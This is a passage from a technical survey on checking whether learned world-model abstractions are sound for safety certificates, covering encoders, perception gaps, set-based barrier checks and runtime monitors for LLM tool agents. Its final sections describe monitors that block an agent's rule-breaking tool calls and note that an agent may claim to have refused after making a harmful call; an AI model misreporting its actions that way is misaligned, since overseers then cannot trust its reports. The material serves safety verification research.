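For linear systems, a calculation with matrices shows whether the defect is finite. Let the concrete state x change at the rate A·x + B·u, let the encoder be z = C·x, and let safety be h = w·x plus a constant. The test has three steps:

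1. Find all directions d for which C·d, C·A·d, C·A²·d and so on are all zero. Two states that differ only in such a direction never differ in z, now or later.
2. Among these directions, find those in which a difference grows over time.
3. Check that w·d is zero for every growing direction.

An encoder passes if safety does not depend on any direction that is both unseen and unstable. In the two-variable system, the x₂ direction is unseen. If a is negative, that direction is also unstable, and safety depends on it because w·d = −ℓ, so the encoder fails. If heat affects the motor, C·A·d is no longer zero, so no direction is unseen and the encoder passes.

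Mootz and colleagues prove that if the encoder passes the test, and the visible part of the state and the starting states are bounded, the defect is finite and every barrier that meets the conditions of the transfer bound carries over. If the encoder fails, no continuous certificate exists, except in degenerate cases. The test does not depend on the controller. Two states with the same latent history receive the same input, even from a controller with memory, so the difference between them develops as if there were no controller. A builder can therefore run the test before training a policy or looking for a barrier.

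The test requires much less than recovering the full state from z, because an encoder may drop anything that dies out or doesn't affect safety. But a finite defect can still be too large to be useful. The theorem also excludes hidden quantities that neither grow nor shrink on their own, such as the level in a tank that slowly fills from a constant leak, so a builder has to examine those separately.

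### The cartpole encoders

A cartpole is a cart that balances a hinged pole by moving back and forth on a track. Mootz and colleagues simulated a cartpole whose cart must stay within 2 metres of the centre, with h = 1 − |p|/2 for a cart at position p. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the input but not on the cart's position or speed, so an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed still allows perfect predictions of the pole's motion. In two runs with identical latent histories, the cart left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 seconds and 1.8 seconds.

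They then trained 60 encoders that compress the four numbers of the cartpole's state into two. Thirty plain encoders learned to make the latent motion predictable and to preserve what an expert controller needs. The other 30 were also trained to let a linear formula recover the cart's position from the latent state. Both kinds imitated the expert equally well.

The defect had to be estimated from samples, in two ways. One method searched the recorded runs for pairs of states with nearly the same latent state but very different values of h. The other moved along a fiber in whichever direction reduced h. The estimate was the larger of the two results. An estimated bound was usable if φ was high enough in some latent states to cover both margins.

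| | Plain encoders | Encoders that keep the cart's position |
|---|---|---|
| Model error γ, range | 0.23 to 2.27 | 0.38 to 3.49 |
| Model error γ, mean | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Fiber defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Usable estimated bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The fiber defect completely separated the two groups of encoders. A defect of 0.803 corresponds to about 1.6 metres of cart position on a track that extends 2 metres each way, and a defect of 0.032 to about 6 centimetres. The model error did not separate the groups, and on average it was slightly higher for the encoders with usable bounds.

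The figure of 29 out of 30 depends on the designer's choice of the rate α, which was 4 here. The count was 3 at a rate of 1, 19 at a rate of 2 and 30 at a rate of 8, because a higher rate shrinks the margin for model error. The count for plain encoders was zero at every rate, since α does not affect the defect.

The counts also don't measure how safely the carts behaved. The carts stayed on the track with 59 of the 60 encoders, including all 29 plain ones in the table, although the bound could not show this for the plain encoders. With the thirtieth plain encoder, the cart ran off the track, and the barrier was still at 0.26 when the cart reached the end.

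None of these bounds is a certificate, because they are estimated from samples and can be too low or too high. Nobody built a safety filter from them. The encoders also received the physical state as input and learned from its true rate of change, advantages that image-based encoders lack. The theory covers encoders that depend only on the current state, but many world models also carry memory from step to step.

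The search for pairs is easy to repeat on any dataset that records the true safety quantity. A pair with nearly equal latent states and very different safety is strong evidence against an encoder, but failing to find one is only weak evidence in its favour, because the recordings may not include the dangerous states that the encoder maps to the same latent state as safe ones.

### Missing information on a real robot

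An encoder of camera images can't keep information the camera didn't record. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied this problem on a real robot arm, using a second sensor to supply the missing information for comparison.

In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. A filter with a colour camera and an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter with only the colour camera failed to lift it in 85% of trials. It often intervened early enough, but it had learned to respond by leaving the pan in place. Its latent model could not represent temperature well and often predicted overheating when lifting the pan would have been safe.

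Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the observations are not enough to tell whether the system is unsafe now. To detect one, they estimate how much of the uncertainty about the label "safe" or "unsafe" an observation removes. They train a simple classifier on the encoder's output and compare its remaining uncertainty with the uncertainty when only the frequency of unsafe states is known. Colour images removed about 22% of the uncertainty and infrared images about 80%. Accuracy was 87% with colour images and 97% with infrared, which made the colour images look much more informative than they were.

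In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera shows a spill once it happens, and by the same measure it removed 96% of the uncertainty about the current state, but it can't show whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened once.

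This is a prediction gap, in which a failure is visible when it occurs but can't be foreseen. A builder can look for one by having the latent model predict several steps ahead on recorded runs and comparing the predictions with the outcomes. Over 16 steps, the two models had almost the same overall F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms (0.988 against 0.991). But averaging over easy cases hid a difference between them. On the runs where they disagreed, the model with the touch sensor was right about three times as often.

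The two gaps violate different conditions for soundness. An estimation gap violates the danger condition if the filter treats a latent state as safe although some of the concrete states behind it are unsafe. A prediction gap violates the step condition. For example, if a full and an empty bottle share a latent state, a model that predicts only what the empty bottle does omits a real step.

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But the training could not add information to the colour images, which still removed only 15% of the uncertainty. The filter had learned how to respond to danger but not how to detect when it was near, so it lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

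For the rice, they lowered the predicted spill probability at which the filter intervenes. They used 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold that would let through about 12% of spilling movements, assuming that new runs resemble the recorded ones. The threshold was 2% for the colour-only model and 24% for the model with the touch sensor. With a full bottle, rice spilled in 14% of trials under either filter. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the colour-only filter allowed pouring in 18% of trials and the touch-sensor filter in 60%. The calibration thus makes up for the colour-only model's missing information by treating most empty bottles as full.

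A 12% error rate per run is also far too high for an invariance certificate. If the runs are independent, a robot that attempts to pour from ten full bottles has about a 72% chance of spilling at least once.

Mootz and colleagues add that measures of information don't capture how the discarded quantity changes over time. Two encoders can discard the same amount of information about safety, but if the discarded quantity decays in one system and grows in the other, the first may be the only one with a usable certificate.

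### Checking a set instead of a point

Even an encoder that keeps everything relevant receives an imperfect estimate of the concrete state. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, therefore evaluate the latent barrier over the whole set of states that are compatible with the measurements. They describe this set as a zonotope, a shape with a centre c and a list of directions g₁, g₂ and so on, along each of which it extends equally far both ways. They pass the zonotope through the encoder layer by layer and round outwards wherever a layer bends it. For a linear barrier w·z + b, the lowest value on the resulting latent set is:

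w·c + b − (|w·g₁| + |w·g₂| + …)

In simulation, a drone carrying a load on a rigid rod had to fly through a gate 1.2 metres wide and 1.2 metres high. The encoder reduced 16 dimensions to 8, and three barriers covered vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the swing of the load. The drone got through in all five scenarios with the set-based check, in one with a check of the centre alone, and in two with a check of the centre plus a fixed safety margin. The full control step took 0.92 of the 20 milliseconds available.

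In 135 of 3,324 evaluations (4.1%), the barrier was positive at the centre of the set and negative elsewhere in it. The average gap between the two values was 12 times as large for vertical clearance as for swing. The fixed margin was therefore too small for the vertical barrier and about five times too large for the swing barrier.

Five scenarios are a small test, and the results did not consistently follow difficulty. The check of the centre failed in the easiest scenario, where the drone flew off course, but succeeded in a harder one. Wu and colleagues also report that they have no formal guarantee yet. The largest model error in 547 recorded steps near the gate was 2.46, and the margins of all three barriers are negative at that value.

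Unlike the fiber, the set covers measurement error around one estimate. A better sensor shrinks the set but doesn't change the fiber, because the encoder determines it. The set-based check can even make a bad encoder look good. If an encoder ignores the swing of the load, uncertainty about the swing adds nothing to the latent set. An encoder that maps every state to one point produces a zero-width latent set, so checking the set is the same as checking the point.

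Wu and colleagues' training objective rewards small latent sets, which on its own would encourage such omissions. To counteract this, they put a larger weight on recovering six hand-made quantities from the latent state, including the clearances and the swing energy. The extra objective for the cartpole encoders is similar, and anyone who rewards small sets needs a similar safeguard.

### States wrongly merged or split

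When the real system has discrete states, such as positions in a game, an encoder can merge two different states or split one state into several. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for each error and applies both to sequence models. These models learn to predict the next move from the moves so far, and nobody has specified their internal state.

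The test for merging takes two sequences of moves that lead to different states, where some continuation is possible after one but not the other, and checks whether the model treats the two sequences differently. The test for splitting takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both.

Checking only the next move can miss both errors. Vafa and colleagues describe a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs into any column that isn't full. A model that ignores the board and always allows all seven columns is right in more than 99% of states, although it merges every state into one. This model would be imprecise but sound for a safety proof, since it allows every real move. Merging does harm when the model predicts the moves of only one of the merged states.

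Their main experiment used directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a simple classifier could identify the current intersection from their internal state in more than 90% of cases. But a model trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1 on the test for splitting, and on the test for merging it found 20% of the continuations that should tell two states apart. A model trained on random routes found nearly all of those continuations but still scored only 0.50 on splitting.

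The taxi models allowed different turns depending on how the taxi had reached an intersection, so at least one of the two sets of turns was wrong. The errors mattered once a ride left the usual route. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on splitting. The best splitting score was 0.53, although the paper's text states that no model exceeded 40%. These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the tests still apply to current models.

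Later work looked for tests that depend less on details such as the probability threshold for counting a move as allowed. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) repeatedly fits a model to small artificial datasets and examines how it extrapolates. If the model has learned the states of the real system, its extrapolations should be consistent with them. For example, a model of planetary orbits should extrapolate in line with Newton's laws.

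Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and tested them against an adversarial opponent instead of by random sampling. The best models chose legal moves up to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. The opponent always plays the legal move after which the model is most likely to reply with an illegal one. It led every model to make illegal moves, and most models did so in close to 100% of games. A model trained on 16 million human games was among the more robust. It made an illegal move in just under 40% of games, and in 86% when the games began with 60 random legal moves.

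Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if it never makes an illegal move. A safety proof instead requires that the model omit no possible move. Their result still matters for safety, because a model that loses track of the board can also omit possible moves. Many of the models also broke down abruptly once a game exceeded 150 moves, the length of the longest game in the training data. An agent that runs indefinitely would eventually exceed any such limit.

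Balogh and Jelasity trained simple classifiers to read the position of the pieces from each model's internal state, and one of their opponents tried to make these classifiers fail. More than 80% of the illegal moves it provoked from models with large training sets were also illegal on the board that the classifier had read. The internal state largely held the correct position, but the model's choice of move hardly depended on it, and training the model to keep the position made almost no difference to how often it broke the rules. An encoder can therefore learn to keep a safety quantity, such as cart position or temperature, well enough for its readout to support the danger condition while the latent model's predictions still violate the step condition. A builder has to test the readout on predicted latent states several steps ahead as well as on freshly encoded ones.

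## Building learned abstractions that come with a soundness argument

Tests on recorded data can expose a bad encoder, but an encoder that passes them may still be unsound. Some researchers therefore build the abstraction together with a proof that it is sound under stated assumptions. The proof can bound the largest error of the learned model, the probability of each error, or the average error. The average error is the easiest to measure, but a bound on it is not enough for an invariance certificate.

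### Compression with a worst-case error bound

In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) use recorded pairs of a state and its successor to verify systems whose equations are unknown. They look for starting states from which the system is sure to reach a goal region without leaving its domain or entering an unsafe region. The system is deterministic and includes its controller, so each concrete state has exactly one successor.

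This is no longer true once an encoder compresses the state. In the paper's example, the state is two numbers, x and y. At each step the new x is x + y and the new y is 0.1x − y. The encoder keeps only the sum z = x + y. The new z is 1.1x, which z alone doesn't determine. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1 and z is 1, then x can be anything from 0 to 1, so the next z can be anything from 0 to 1.1. A latent state therefore leads to a set of possible successors, one for each concrete state on its fiber. A latent model that predicts a single value, such as 0.55, violates the step condition even if it is right on average.

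The encoder is a neural network restricted to convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line segment between any two of their points. Reed and colleagues chose this restriction to map regions into the latent space efficiently. They add further conditions to keep each fiber in one piece. If a fiber had two distant pieces, its successors could form two distant clusters, and a single interval around both would include a lot of behavior that the system never shows.

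The published conditions don't quite guarantee this. A network that receives x and y and computes log(1 + eˣ) + log(1 + e⁻ˣ) meets them, but gives the same value at x = 2 and x = −2 and a lower one in between. The method can still cover both pieces with one wider set, so it remains sound but loses precision.

The next step is to transfer the regions to the abstract state space. An abstract state counts as unsafe if any unsafe concrete state maps to it, so unsafe regions grow. The induced safe set of Lutkus and colleagues follows the same rule. For example, if the states with x between 0.5 and 0.6 and y between 0 and 0.1 are unsafe, every z from 0.5 to 0.7 counts as unsafe, although harmless states such as x = y = 0.3 also map there.

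Goal regions shrink in the abstraction, because an abstract state can count as in the goal only if every concrete state that maps to it is. Suppose the goal requires x and y to be at least 0.8 each. Goal states then map to values of z from 1.6 upwards, but the state x = 1, y = 0.7 has z = 1.7 and is outside the goal. The system is certain to be in the goal only when z is at least 1.8. Everything outside the latent domain gets a single label that counts as dangerous.

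Nobody can compute these images exactly for a neural network, so Reed and colleagues send 500,000 random points from each region through the encoder, draw the smallest convex shape around the results and widen it by a margin. The necessary margin can be much larger than their formula implies. For example, if the encoder keeps two of 26 coordinates and the region is a ball of radius 1, the image is a disc of radius 1. But when 500,000 points are drawn evenly from the ball, the furthest image is typically only about 0.8 from the origin of the disc, so the margin has to be about 0.2, while the formula gives 0.00016. The discrepancy probably matters less in the paper's own 26-dimensional experiment, because it sampled only physically possible combinations of values, which fill far fewer dimensions.

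### From regression errors to extra transitions

Reed and colleagues fill in the table of steps using Gaussian process regression, which gives a prediction for each input and a number σ that grows where data are sparse. Because z alone doesn't determine its successor, the model has a second input, c, for what the encoder dropped (x in the example). A neural network infers c from the concrete states in the training data. During verification, c takes every value in its range.

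The error of a prediction is at most σ·B, where B is an upper limit on how sharply the true function can bend. Suppose the predictions for one latent cell range from 0.32 to 0.48, and the error bound is 0.05. The real successors then lie between 0.27 and 0.53. If cells are 0.1 wide, the table must include steps to four cells, two of them only because of the error bound. Where data are sparse, σ is large, so the table gets many such extra steps and the proof tends to fail.

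The largest test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in a room with obstacles. Its neural controller received 24 distance readings and the direction to the goal, which made the system 26-dimensional, and the encoder reduced this to two dimensions. Over five trials, the method verified about 48% of the latent volume, with a stated confidence of at least 99.99%. Building the abstraction took about 6,200 seconds (1.7 hours) on average, most of it spent bounding the regression's output.

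A full grid in 26 dimensions would have been infeasible, but this comparison overstates the method's advantage. In a room with fixed obstacles, the robot's position determines all the distance readings, so the system has only two independent quantities. The latent space looked like a flipped and rescaled map of the room. The robot with 13 joints, whose angles and speeds vary independently, would be a much harder test.

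The other half of the latent volume may still be safe. In a six-dimensional example with an obstacle, about 60% of the runs that started in the region marked as certain to fail were safe, because the unsafe region had grown so much in the latent space. In the robot example, one latent cell near an obstacle contained the starting points of both a safe and an unsafe run, so no sound proof could have covered that cell.

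An encoder can also improve precision. In a three-dimensional system that spirals towards a resting point, a table learned in the original space couldn't show that the system reaches that point, because slowly changing quantities created self-loops in the table. The encoder removed these loops by mixing slow and fast quantities, and the method then verified practically the whole latent space. A table built from the known equations verified all of the original space, so the encoder compensated here for missing equations rather than for too many dimensions.

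### What the worst-case proof assumes

The stated confidence covers only the random sampling of the regions, not uncertainty about B. If B is too small, the table omits steps the real system can take. Reed and colleagues derive B from a limit on how fast the system's next state can change with its current one, which somebody has to know or estimate. They also assume the true function is extremely close to one of the very smooth functions their regression uses. Such a function always exists for continuous dynamics, but the more closely it has to follow a sharp bend, the larger B generally becomes, and every error bound grows with B.

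Distance readings don't change continuously, because they jump when a beam moves past the edge of an obstacle. Reed and colleagues argue that varying c fills in the values between the two sides of the jump, so the model still contains both. This makes the model less precise near obstacles, where the unverified cells are.

The method also requires knowing every state the system can reach in one step from its domain. All the experiments use the domain itself as this set. This assumes that the system never leaves the domain, which is part of what the proof should establish. If the system can leave, a state outside the domain may share a latent state with one inside, and the model then treats the two alike. The tank example had the same coverage error, because its labels stopped at 8 metres.

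The proof requires full knowledge of the current state, a system without noise and a fixed controller. Retraining the controller means building the table again. The surroundings must also stay fixed because moving a chair changes the distance readings at many positions, and therefore what the controller does there.

### Confidence intervals for a camera's errors

Engineers can often model a robot's mechanics much better than its vision. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) therefore learn only the perception errors. They assume that the controller and the equations of motion are known and deterministic, and that all randomness comes from the surroundings, such as image noise, which makes the estimated state differ from the true one.

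One of their examples is a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. A neural network estimates its position from noisy pictures. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the car's positions and speeds into 1,008 tiles, and the possible estimation errors into 11 bins.
2. Place the car in each tile, take 100 pictures and count how many errors fall into each bin.
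3. Turn each count into a confidence interval for the true probability. If half the pictures fall into one bin, the interval runs from about 35% to 65%.
4. Use the equations to find the tiles that the car can reach from each combination of tile and error.
5. Let a model checker find the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow.

The result of the first four steps is an interval MDP.

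The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − α, the intervals contain the true probabilities, and if they do, a run succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. Here α limits the risk that unrepresentative data produce wrong intervals, while β limits the risk that a single run fails when the intervals are right. If α is 5% and 1 − β is 69%, then out of 100 teams that each collect their own data and get this result, about 95 or more should have a system that succeeds at least 69% of the time. A smaller α widens the intervals, so the model checker's calculation includes worse cases and the guaranteed probability of success falls.

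In a second example, an agent had to get within 2 units of a target without hitting a wall. With α at 5%, the guaranteed probability of success was 69% from the far corner and 84% from a point near the target. The agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs in each of four test sets in the training environment, so the guarantee was true but loose. The guarantee depended heavily on tile size, rising from 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide to 69.5% with tiles 0.75 units wide.

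The 99.9% guarantee that Peper and colleagues report for the car applies to starting states high on the slope at or near top speed, only a few steps from the goal. In both examples, the model contained every run they observed, but only about a fifth of the transitions out of a typical state appeared in both the model and the data.

### Gaps between the algorithm and the theorem

The published algorithm computes intervals only for errors that occurred at least once in a tile. An error that never appears in 100 pictures can still have a probability of up to 5.9% at the paper's confidence level, so the model should allow for unobserved errors too.

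The algorithm also divides α among the 11 error bins but not among the tiles. With α at 5%, each tile has up to a 5% chance of having a wrong interval, so about 50 of the 1,008 tiles could have one. Dividing α among the tiles as well would fix this, but it would raise the upper limit for an unseen error from 5.9% to 12.2% and so lower the guaranteed probability of success.

The third gap is that the algorithm computes the car's next state only at the corners of each cell. A neural controller may choose a different action inside the cell, and the table then omits a step the car can actually take, as happened with the tank whose builder simulated only midpoints.

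### Why the guarantee stays in the training environment

The intervals describe the network's error rate under the conditions in which the pictures were taken. Different lighting can double that rate, and the proof does not limit the increase. The theorem is still true, but its premise does not hold in the new environment.

Even without a permanent change, errors have to be independent from one step to the next. Suppose a camera misjudges the position in 2% of pictures. If the errors are independent, the probability of five in a row is about 3 in a billion. If they all come from the one day in 50 that is foggy, it is 2%. The interval for a single picture is the same in both cases. The robot on the wet floor had the same problem.

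Peper and colleagues check a new environment by collecting data there and calculating, for each tile, the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. A second theorem turns the result into a guarantee for the new environment, but only if the old intervals fit every tile. Many tiles have too little data to check this, so the researchers report the result for the median tile. Half the tiles can fit worse than the median, and these may include every tile next to a wall.

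In the example with the target, the median was between 65% and 78% when the environment hadn't changed, and zero in all ten changed environments. But each change reduced the agent's success rate to about 50% or less. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes because they couldn't establish whether the old model still applied. The check therefore detects an environment in which the agent is already failing badly, but its value for gradual changes is unknown.

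Other methods give a similar confidence guarantee for a barrier function instead of a table. In *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues (2025) allow parts of the state to be latent, meaning unobserved. They start from a prior distribution over possible equations, update it with noisy measurements and draw sample systems from the result. They use some of these systems to construct a barrier and the rest to test it. If the barrier passes, it holds for the true system with high probability, provided the true equations are polynomials of the assumed form and the prior is right.

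Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, place barriers in the latent space of an autoencoder. They compute a strict and a lenient barrier from sampled runs, then train the agent further on states between the two. They assume that training runs are representative of deployment runs and call this assumption trivial, but it is the one most likely to fail for an agent in the open world.

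### Discrete models with a bound on the average error

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) describes how to turn such a policy into a form that a model checker can analyze. The method runs the policy and trains an autoencoder whose latent state is a short string of bits. It also learns the probabilities of moving from one string to another and a simplified policy that takes only the bits as input. The formal guarantee applies to this simplified policy.

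Some bits of the latent state are copies of safety labels, such as "the pole has tipped too far". As long as the agent can observe these labels, no latent state mixes safe and unsafe concrete states, so the danger condition holds by construction. The remaining question is whether the learned steps are right.

To measure this, let L be the average difference between the true probabilities of the next latent state and the learned ones. (For each state and action, the difference is the largest disagreement about the probability of any set of latent states.) The average runs over the states that the simplified policy visits in the real environment, weighted by how much time it spends in each. Let d be a discount factor just below 1, so that reaching danger after t steps counts only dᵗ. The average gap between the real and the modelled discounted probability of reaching danger is then at most:

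d · L / (1 − d)

The formula comes from adding up the errors at each step. Each step contributes L on average, multiplied by a weight that shrinks by the factor d every time, and the weights d + d² + d³ + … sum to d / (1 − d). The average stays at L only because the policy's long-run distribution over states doesn't change from one step to the next. The proof therefore requires a fixed policy and an environment that keeps returning to the same states. Simulated tasks meet this condition because they restart after every failure.

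Nobody knows L exactly, but running the policy gives an estimate. The bound is "probably approximately correct", meaning that the estimate is within a chosen distance of the true value with a chosen confidence. Estimating L to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 30,000 steps. But if d is 0.99, the formula multiplies the uncertainty in L by 99, so getting the final bound to within 0.01 takes about 290 million steps.

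With a discount d of 0.99, a robot that is certain to fall after 500 steps has a discounted probability of falling of only 0.7%. Raising d to 0.9999 gives late dangers more weight, but it also raises the multiplier to 9,999.

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) includes L itself in the training objective instead of a substitute, and learning is up to ten times as fast. On five standard control tasks, with between 512 and 16,384 latent states, the simplified policies performed about as well as the originals. The estimated upper limits on L ranged from 0.13 to 0.65. With d at 0.99, the formula turns these into bounds of 13 to 64 on the gap between two probabilities, but that gap can never exceed 1. The bound would be informative only if L were below about 0.01.

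The models may be much better than these figures indicate. Delgrange and colleagues estimate L from the probability the model gave to the latent state that came next. If the next state is a fair coin flip between two labels, even a perfect model gives each a probability of 50%, so the estimate is 0.5 although L is zero. Overestimating L keeps the bound valid but makes it very loose for systems with real randomness.

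*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) uses such models as building blocks. In an environment made up of rooms, an agent learns a latent policy for each room, and a planner given the layout selects which policy to use next.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose a delivery robot's model of a warehouse is wrong only about one passage, where it predicts no collisions although a collision is certain. If the robot enters the passage once in 100,000 steps, L is 0.00001, and with d at 0.99 the average gap is at most 0.1%. This bound is correct because the robot spends nearly all its time elsewhere. But at one step per second, the robot collides about once every 28 hours.

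An invariance certificate fails completely here because the step from the passage to the collision is missing from the table. No value of L above zero can rule out a missing step like this, because the average error can be small even if the error is total in a place the robot rarely visits.

Delgrange and colleagues do prove a bound for individual states. If two concrete states share a latent state, their discounted probabilities of reaching danger differ by at most the average bound times (1/p + 1/q), where p and q are the shares of time the policy spends in each. For states as rare as the passage, this bound is about 200. It is informative only for states the robot visits often, where ordinary testing would also have found the problem.

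The error also becomes more likely to matter once an agent uses the model to improve its policy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes an environment in which the old policy almost never enters one region. Every action there is harmful, but the learned model assigns a large reward to a state there, and this mistake hardly affects the average error. The best policy under the model goes straight to that region. The old value of L does not protect against this because it averages the error over the states that the old policy visited.

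Their other example concerns merged states. An agent reaches state A in 99% of runs and state B in 1%, and its encoder gives both the same label. Under the old policy the two look alike, because the agent almost never tries the action that distinguishes them. That action earns 2 points in A and loses 200 in B. Once the agent discovers the 2-point reward, it takes the action every time, and its average return is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 200 = −0.02 points per run. Separate labels would have prevented this, but the data from the old policy gave the agent no reason to use them.

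*Deep SPI* addresses this by changing the policy slowly. Each update may multiply the probability of an action by at most a constant C between 1 and 2. If C is 1.5, an action with a probability of 0.1% needs 16 updates to exceed 50%. During those updates, the agent collects data about the action's consequences, so the model and the encoder can adjust. On a standard set of Atari games, the method matched or exceeded strong existing ones. But Delgrange and colleagues prove only that the expected reward doesn't drop by more than a bounded amount, which still allows a rare disaster if frequent small gains offset it. The agent also learns about a dangerous action by trying it, which is acceptable in a video game but not in a warehouse.

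Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, criticises current estimates of abstraction error for being too conservative and assuming a fixed data distribution. In the paper's example, a delivery agent trained in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a promising shortcut. The agent's model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the model has no data on the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified, and that the agent estimate the error separately for each region and update these estimates as data come in.

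The paper proposes a research agenda but no algorithm. A builder can already apply part of the idea by giving every latent state with too little data the catch-all label, which counts as dangerous. This makes the model less precise, but it turns an unknown error into a failed proof. The remaining latent states still need an error bound that holds for each concrete state they cover. Data can't provide that bound without an assumption such as smoothness.

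The three approaches compare as follows.

| | Learned part | Main assumptions | Guarantee | What would make it false or useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | An encoder and the set of possible next latent states | A correct limit on smoothness, no noise, a fully known state, a known reachable domain, a fixed controller and fixed surroundings | Every run from a verified latent state reaches the goal safely, with a stated confidence in the mapping of regions | Sharper changes than assumed, too small a sampling margin, a moved obstacle |
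| Peper and colleagues | Intervals for the probability of each perception error | Known motion and controller, independent errors, the same environment as in training | With confidence 1 − α, runs succeed with probability at least 1 − β | Fog or new lighting, errors missing from the data, an α that covers only one tile |
| Delgrange and colleagues | Latent states made of bits, their transition probabilities and a simplified policy | A fixed policy, an environment that keeps returning to the same states, observable safety labels | With a chosen confidence, a limit on the average gap between real and modelled discounted probabilities | A changed policy makes it false; a rare danger can leave it true but useless |

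## Choosing abstract states for agents that use software and language

Many AI agents act through software instead of motors. A language model reads a request, calls a tool such as "look up reservation" or "delete file", reads the result and chooses the next call. A short list of facts, such as "the user is authenticated" or "a backup exists", can describe the agent's situation, so the builder doesn't need a learned encoder. Each combination of facts is an abstract state. Writing the list is easier than modelling a robot's surroundings, but it is hard to make sure that each fact is true whenever the abstract state lists it as true.

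### Who defines the facts and who sets them

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for such agents. A state typically records the task, the agent's memory and its past tool calls, along with facts such as "authenticated", "personal data exposed" or "budget exceeded". A typical rule forbids the agent from accessing data in any state that lacks the fact "authenticated".

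Some systems build the table of states from a plan or record that the language model produced. Others fix the table in advance and let the language model take any step in it. A fixed table over-approximates the agent because it contains every decision the language model could make. The table must still correctly describe what the tools do and what other people do while the agent acts.

Somebody also has to translate the written policy into facts and rules, and language models often do part of this work. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote planning problems that were formally valid in 96.1% of cases but matched the intended meaning in only 24.8%. Another tool translated 44.4% of requirements correctly on its own and 86.1% when a user could resolve ambiguities. These results are old, but a wrong translation is still hard to notice because a verifier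 accepts any valid formula, even one that doesn't match the policy.

During a run, evidence for a fact can come from the real system, the record of tool calls or the agent's own account. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, rank these sources in that order. To test whether an agent has done harm, they measure the state of the environment wherever they can. They use the record of tool calls only when they can't, because a call shows what the agent tried to do but not whether it worked. They rank the agent's account last because an agent may claim to have refused after making a harmful call.

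### Soteria: proofs about plans

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) takes most facts from the record of tool calls and relies on contracts and policy rules. A tool's contract specifies the conditions its inputs must meet and what the tool then guarantees about its result. A policy rule constrains the sequence of calls. For example, an airline agent may cancel a reservation only after a check shows that the customer hasn't flown any part of it.

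The abstract state consists of what the plan knows about its variables, plus a log of calls with their inputs and results. Soteria handles a request as follows:

1. A language model writes a plan as a graph with branches, such as "if the booking is at most 24 hours old, cancel it; otherwise refuse".
2. A program follows every path through the graph. After each call, it adds the call to the log and the contract's guarantee to what the plan knows.
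3. An automated verifier checks that every call's inputs meet the contract, that the plan can't get stuck, and that the log at the end of every path obeys every rule.
4. If a check fails, the language model gets the error message and tries again, up to eight times.
5. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any call that would break a contract or rule. It stops the run if a tool's result contradicts its contract.

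The proof in step 3 covers only finite plans, because Soteria rejects plans with loops, but the monitor covers runs of any length, by the same induction as for the tank. An empty log breaks no rule against forbidden calls, and the monitor allows a call only if the log with that call added still breaks none. Rules that require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it, have to be checked against the plan or at the end of the task.

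He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and computer work. They wrote 98 rules, and Soteria's agents broke none of them. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, achieved these results:

| Share of tasks | Airline | Retail | Computer work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with no safeguard | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| Completed with no safeguard and no violation | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
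| Completed with Soteria, no violation | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

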